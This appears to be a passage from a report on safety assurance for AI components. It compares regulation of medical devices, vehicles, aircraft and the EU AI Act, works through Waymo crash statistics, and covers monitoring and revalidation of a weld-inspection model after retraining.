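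A pfd of 12.6% would be far too high for the weld model, which must miss no more than one defect in 300. It can be acceptable for eye screening because the disease usually develops slowly, patients can be tested again the next year, and many would otherwise not have been tested at all. The FDA decides whether a device's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use, so it does not require every device to reach the same sensitivity.

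Many medical devices assist a doctor instead of working alone. For software that helps radiologists find and characterise suspected cancers, a binding US regulation requires evidence that the device improves their performance. In a typical reader study, several doctors interpret the same cases with and without the device. Such a study measures automation bias and shared mistakes directly if it includes enough cases that the device gets wrong. The weld site's trial with 11 missed defects applies the same idea on a very small scale.

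In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers describe their training and test data, report performance for relevant patient groups, and explain how they will manage the device over its life. Approval still depends heavily on the performance study. Manufacturers also have to submit a risk analysis and software records, but no general rule requires them to connect this evidence in an assurance case.

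Under the UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002, an independent approved body assesses most devices above the lowest risk class, and the manufacturer has to provide a clinical evaluation. Manufacturers can declare for themselves that their lowest-risk devices comply, so these devices can go on sale without anyone outside the company reviewing the evidence. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees the approved bodies and can act against unsafe devices.

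### Where medicine uses assurance cases

Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body, are the best-known American example of devices with safety assurance cases. The FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with them between 2005 and 2009, including injuries and deaths. The causes included software errors, confusing controls, failed alarms and broken parts. No accuracy study could cover all of these, and in its 2014 guidance the FDA recommended that manufacturers submit a safety assurance case. In it, the manufacturer starts from the claim that the pump is adequately safe for its intended use, then shows how the design deals with each hazard.

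The English health service also uses safety cases, but for digital systems in general. Its standard DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to keep a log of hazards and write a clinical safety case report. A suitably trained clinician must approve the report. A companion standard, DCB0160, places similar duties on the hospital or other organisation that uses the system. An AI product may therefore need a performance study to enter the market as a medical device, and a safety case before an English hospital can use it.

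A model's sensitivity doesn't measure whether anyone receives its alerts in time. Suppose a model detects strokes on brain scans with a sensitivity of 95%, but its alerts go to a computer that nobody watches at night. The study result is still correct, but patients who arrive at night get no benefit. A safety case should include a claim that someone receives the alert in time, with evidence from the hospital.

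### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a binding law covering many sectors. Its main safety duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which include systems for certain listed purposes, such as some uses in critical infrastructure, and AI in products that must undergo outside assessment under EU law. An amending law postponed these duties in July 2026 (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Suppliers in late 2026 therefore have time to prepare the evidence but do not yet have to provide it under the Act.

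The Act asks for evidence on these subjects:

- **Risk management.** The provider identifies risks, reduces them and repeats the process throughout the system's life.
- **Data.** Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.
- **Records.** The provider keeps technical documentation, including test reports, and the system automatically logs its operation.
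- **Human oversight.** People must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.
- **Accuracy and robustness.** The provider states the level of accuracy and how it measured it, and shows that the system copes with errors and cyberattacks.

The Act sets no minimum accuracy or level of statistical confidence, and it does not require a structured safety argument. A provider could file a separate document for each subject without explaining how the documents together show that the system is safe. An assurance case could explain this and would let an assessor see, for example, which safety claim depends on the data being representative.

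The EU AI Act's requirements apply directly to many AI medical devices because EU device law requires an outside assessment of them. The assessor can check both sets of requirements together. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed ending this direct application to devices. The requirements already don't apply directly to vehicles and aircraft. Their manufacturers follow sector rules, and EU lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when writing those rules. EASA started its rulemaking on trustworthy AI for this reason.

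### The sectors compared

| Sector | What the manufacturer submits | Who reviews it | Role of a measured figure | Structured safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles, EU | System description, scenarios, test results and safety documents | National approval authority or its technical service | Supports a comparison with manual driving | Required in substance; by name if UN Regulation No. 185 takes effect |
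| Self-driving vehicles, US | No federal safety case; the manufacturer certifies compliance with general standards | NHTSA, mainly after sale | No federal limit for automated driving | Encouraged by UL 4600 |
| Self-driving vehicles, UK | Details still to come under the 2024 Act | Government authorities | A careful and competent driver is the benchmark | Expected, following the UN rules |
| Aircraft, EU and US | Plans, development records, tests and a safety assessment | EASA or the FAA, with some delegated specialists | Strict limits for aircraft functions, but no failure rate for software | Not generally required |
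| Medical devices, US | Performance study, risk analysis and software records | FDA | Often decisive | Recommended for infusion pumps |
| Medical devices, UK | Clinical evaluation and technical documents | Approved body, except for the lowest-risk devices | Often decisive | Required by the English health service for digital systems |

Much of the variation comes from differences in the harm a failure can cause. A misread retinal image can harm one patient, and another test may catch the error. A failed flight control could kill hundreds within minutes. Self-driving vehicles are in between, since a crash usually harms a few people, but every vehicle in a fleet runs the same software and can repeat the mistake. An average failure rate is a better guide to total harm in medicine than in aviation, where regulators try to prevent even one catastrophic failure.

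The sectors also have different data. Hospitals see many patients with common diseases, so a manufacturer can assemble a trial with 198 confirmed cases. The weld site would need two years to produce as many defects. Self-driving fleets record a great deal of ordinary driving but few severe crashes, so Waymo combines predicted rates with tests of dangerous situations. Aircraft accidents are too rare for accident counts to show that a new design is safe before it enters service.

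Regulatory history explains much of the remaining difference in what regulators accept. Habli and colleagues recount that British nuclear sites adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. The railways followed after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham crash, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people. Aviation regulators had less reason to change, because their process-based checks on software had worked well. Medical regulators were used to judging treatments by clinical trials.

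Safety cases are particularly difficult to adopt under American vehicle law. Sidley points out that federal vehicle safety standards have to be specific and objective, so that a manufacturer can tell whether its vehicle complies. A safety case does not fit easily into such a standard because an assessor has to judge whether its argument is good enough. NHTSA could require manufacturers to write one, but it would still need a clear rule for deciding when a case had failed.

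## Using operating records and handling changes after approval

Once an AI component is in service, each further demand it handles without a failure tightens the estimate of the failure rate used in a reliability argument. Operating experience also tests the assumptions behind the claims in an assurance case.

The weld model missed none of 1,422 test defects, so its supplier can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 475. Five years of use bring another 500 defects. If the site could see every miss and saw none, the bound would tighten to one in 642. But the site learns of a miss only when the inspector catches the defect, and the inspector is assumed in the safety case to catch 70% of them. The 500 defects then count as about 350 tests, and the bound is one in 591.

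A single event can matter far more to an assurance case than to a crash rate. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) describe how a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. This adds one injury to a crash rate, but it would disprove any claim in a safety case that the car always responds safely after a collision, regardless of mileage. The developers would then have to ask what else their hazard analysis left out.

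### How many miles are enough?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving vehicles would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. They used American rates per 100 million miles of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes. The first row of results uses the same formula as the failure-free weld test, and all three rows are for 95% confidence:

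| What the vehicles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

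A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula, and it hardly affects the two larger figures for deaths, since each assumes more than 90 deaths. The death rate for human drivers also changes, which is a more lasting difficulty. In 1994 it was 1.73 per 100 million miles, so 173 million failure-free miles would have been enough.

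### What the driverless record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first result. This does not complete their test, which requires one unchanged system to drive the whole distance without a death. Their benchmark also covers every kind of American road, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets in five areas and leaves out freeways.

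Waymo compares its crashes with police records from the same areas, weighted towards the districts where its cars drive most. The counts below are derived from its published rates and reductions. The intervals come from a separate calculation that uses those counts and treats the human rate as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
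| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's researchers. The most recent paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, it found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmarks.

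Teoh and colleagues, at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, checked the comparison independently in a preprint covering about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, which human drivers seldom report to the police, so the researchers read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Waymo's rate of crashes that met this test was 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). For crashes with cyclists it was 1.19, but this was based on only three crashes, and the interval of 0.38 to 3.69 is too wide to show whether Waymo's rate was higher or lower than the human rate.

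The size of the improvement depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's figure gives more weight to busy districts and adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. Waymo's rate there is 0.67, which is below both benchmarks, by 90% and 47% respectively. The 47% figure understates the difference because it counts every alleged injury in a Waymo crash but only the human crashes reported to the police.

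Teoh and colleagues also point out that almost half of the Waymo cars in the crashes they sampled were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. Both comparisons use average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so they do not show that the cars are safer than the careful and competent driver in the new UN rules.

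The record therefore settles the comparison with average drivers on these streets for injuries of any severity and for serious injuries, but not for deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. A fleet would need to have no more than one over that distance to be statistically significantly better. Waymo does not publish its number of fatal crashes separately and says that it has not driven far enough to judge.

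The record also contains little data from new places. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's cities have little snow, so the results don't show how safely the cars drive in it.

### Monitoring claims in use

An assurance case makes several claims that may stop being true, and each needs an indicator that would reveal the change. Lee and colleagues propose linking claims to live measurements for this purpose. The weld site might use these thresholds:

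| Claim | Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses no more than one defect in 300. | Defects that the model cleared and someone else found | One | Investigate |
| | | Two within a year | Stop using the model |
| The test films represent the site's welds. | Defects partly hidden by the weld's edge | Four within a year | Send such welds for ultrasound and test the model on more of them |
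| The model flags no more than one sound weld in ten. | False alarms in the last 1,000 sound welds | More than 120 | Check the scanner and the films |
| The inspector misses no more than 30% of what the model misses. | Known defects mixed into ordinary work | Two missed out of 11 | Run a larger trial |

A threshold has to balance false alarms against missed changes. If the model is exactly at its limit, the site has about a 2% chance of finding two misses in a given year, so it will seldom stop a satisfactory model. If the share of partly hidden defects rises from 1% to 5%, as in the earlier example, the model's probability of failure on demand (pfd) rises to 0.0118, but the site still has only a 20% chance of finding two misses in the following year. Monitoring the assumed defect mix gives a much earlier warning than counting failures, because the count of partly hidden defects has about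 a 70% chance of reaching four after this shift, compared with about 2% if nothing has changed.

Software can also compare features such as film density and pipe thickness with those of the test films. Each comparison adds a chance of a false alarm. If the site checks 20 features each month, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, staff will investigate more than two false alarms a year on average. A stricter setting of 0.1% reduces this to about one every four years but delays the detection of small shifts. Even a true alarm shows only that the films have changed, so the site still has to test whether the model reads the new ones well.

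A near miss at the weld site is a defect that the model clears and the inspector catches. If both readers are at their limits, this happens about once in four years. They would both miss a defect about once in ten years, and it would probably stay hidden. Even if the site scanned 5% of the cleared welds with ultrasound, it would find such a defect only about once in 200 years. Near-miss reports are therefore the main direct evidence of trouble. Each should record the model's version and score, the type of defect, and whether the inspector gave a verdict before seeing the output. A year without near-miss reports is reassuring only if the inspectors still catch the known defects mixed into their work.

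ONR suggests that operators can later relax early controls that experience shows to be unnecessary. The weld site could apply this to the second inspector it uses in the first few months, but a few months without a known miss would not justify the change. At 100 defects a year, even six such months would provide almost no evidence that the miss rate is within a limit of one in 300.

### What still applies after retraining

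Suppose the supplier retrains the weld model with extra films of lack of fusion. ONR says that not every change calls for complete revalidation and that an impact assessment should decide how much to repeat. For this change, the assessment might find:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard study, tolerable risk and fault tree | Still apply, if the model's job is the same |
| Records and labels of the existing films | Still apply; the new films need their own |
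| Tests of the scanner and surrounding software | Still apply, apart from a check that the new model works with them |
| Miss rate and false-alarm rate | Repeat |
| Inspector trial | Repeat, because the new model misses different defects |
| Monitoring thresholds | Recalculate from the new results |

The supplier cannot add the old model's 1,422 successes to the new model's record, because retraining can change the answer on any film. Take the earlier mix of 80% pores, 15% wormholes and 5% lack of fusion. The old model misses 0.05%, 0.1% and 1% of them, which gives a pfd of 0.00105. Retraining cuts the misses for lack of fusion to 0.2% but raises those for pores to 0.5%. The new pfd is

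(0.80 × 0.005) + (0.15 × 0.001) + (0.05 × 0.002) = 0.00425,

which is above the limit of 0.0033, although the model has improved at the task the supplier was working on. It would still pass 100 fresh tests 65% of the time. A supplier who pooled the results would then have 1,522 successes and would claim a pfd below 0.002, less than half the true figure.

Waymo's crash figures pool many software versions in this way. Waymo says that dividing the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and that it relies on its safety case to approve each release. Between March and June 2026, the fleet covered about four million miles a week. Human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes over that distance, so Waymo could show within weeks that a new version used throughout the fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do. Showing the same for deaths would take most of a year without a death, even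 at the higher human rate from the insurance institute's data. The evidence also arrives only after the public has been exposed to the new version.

### Justifying partial reuse

The simplest way to reuse evidence is to limit the change. If the supplier only lowers the score at which the model flags a film, the model will still flag every film it flagged before. The number of misses cannot rise, so the old test still supports the claim about misses, and the supplier has to repeat only the false-alarm test and the inspector trial. The site could also train a separate model for a new alloy and leave the old model unchanged. The old evidence then still applies to the old alloy, provided the site sends each film to the right model.

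After full retraining, the supplier can test the new version on the same films instead of relying on the old results. An independent team keeps the 1,422 films sealed and tells the developers only whether a new version passed. A model exactly at the limit has a 0.87% chance of passing without a miss, so if the team tests five inadequate versions, the chance that any of them passes is at most 4.3%. With the shorter test of 898 films, that chance could be as high as 23%. This method assumes that the films still represent the site's welds and that the developers have never seen them. After five attempts, the team needs new films.

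Another method compares the outputs of the two versions. The new model's pfd cannot exceed the old one's plus the chance that the new model misses a defect that the old one caught. Experts need to examine only the films that the old model flagged and the new one clears, which greatly reduces labelling. But the uncertainties in the two terms add up. With the old model's 97.5% bound at one in 386, the supplier would need about 5,000 defects without a new miss to stay within one in 300 at 95% confidence overall. This is practical for a fleet of cars with plenty of unlabelled images, but for the weld site a fresh test of 898 defects is much easier.

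The assessor can also base a prior for conservative Bayesian inference on the old result. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that the old pfd was at most one in 475, and 90% sure that retraining made it no worse. The doubts add up to at most 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the new model meets the old bound. Fifty clean tests then bring the worst-case chance of missing the next defect below one in 300, though they do not give 95% confidence in that limit. If the assessor is only 50% sure that retraining did no harm, getting below one in 300 takes about 265 clean tests.

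The argument depends on the belief that the new model is no worse than the old one, which is hard to justify. Nine earlier updates that did no harm would support about 91% confidence in that belief, by the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods. But the supplier would know that those updates did no harm only if it had tested each one thoroughly.

### Approving a class of changes in advance

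In the United States, a manufacturer of a medical device can ask the FDA to approve certain future changes along with the device itself. Congress gave the FDA explicit power to do this in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the FDA to review
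- a modification protocol, covering how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against stated criteria and release the update
- an impact assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol, keeps records and stays within the device's intended use. A version that fails the tests cannot be released under the plan, and a significant change outside the plan needs its own review.

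The regulator is then approving a rule for accepting models, so it has to consider what the rule would allow over many updates. Suppose a device detects 87% of cases, and its plan allows each version to be up to one percentage point worse than the last. Five updates could lower detection to 82% without breaking the rule. A fixed minimum prevents this, as does comparing every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed.

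A British nuclear site could propose a similar plan to ONR, since its licence already requires it to classify modifications by their safety significance. For the weld model, the plan might allow the supplier to lower the flagging threshold or to retrain on more films of the same welds from the same scanner. A retrained version would have to pass the sealed test without missing a defect and flag no more than one sound weld in ten. Inspectors would also have to repeat their trial with defects that the new version had missed during development. The site would keep the old version ready in case the new one caused problems.

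The plan should also state when it expires. Permission to retrain would end after five attempts on the sealed films, or earlier if the count of partly hidden defects reached its threshold, because the films would then no longer represent the site's welds. A new alloy or scanner would need a separate submission.
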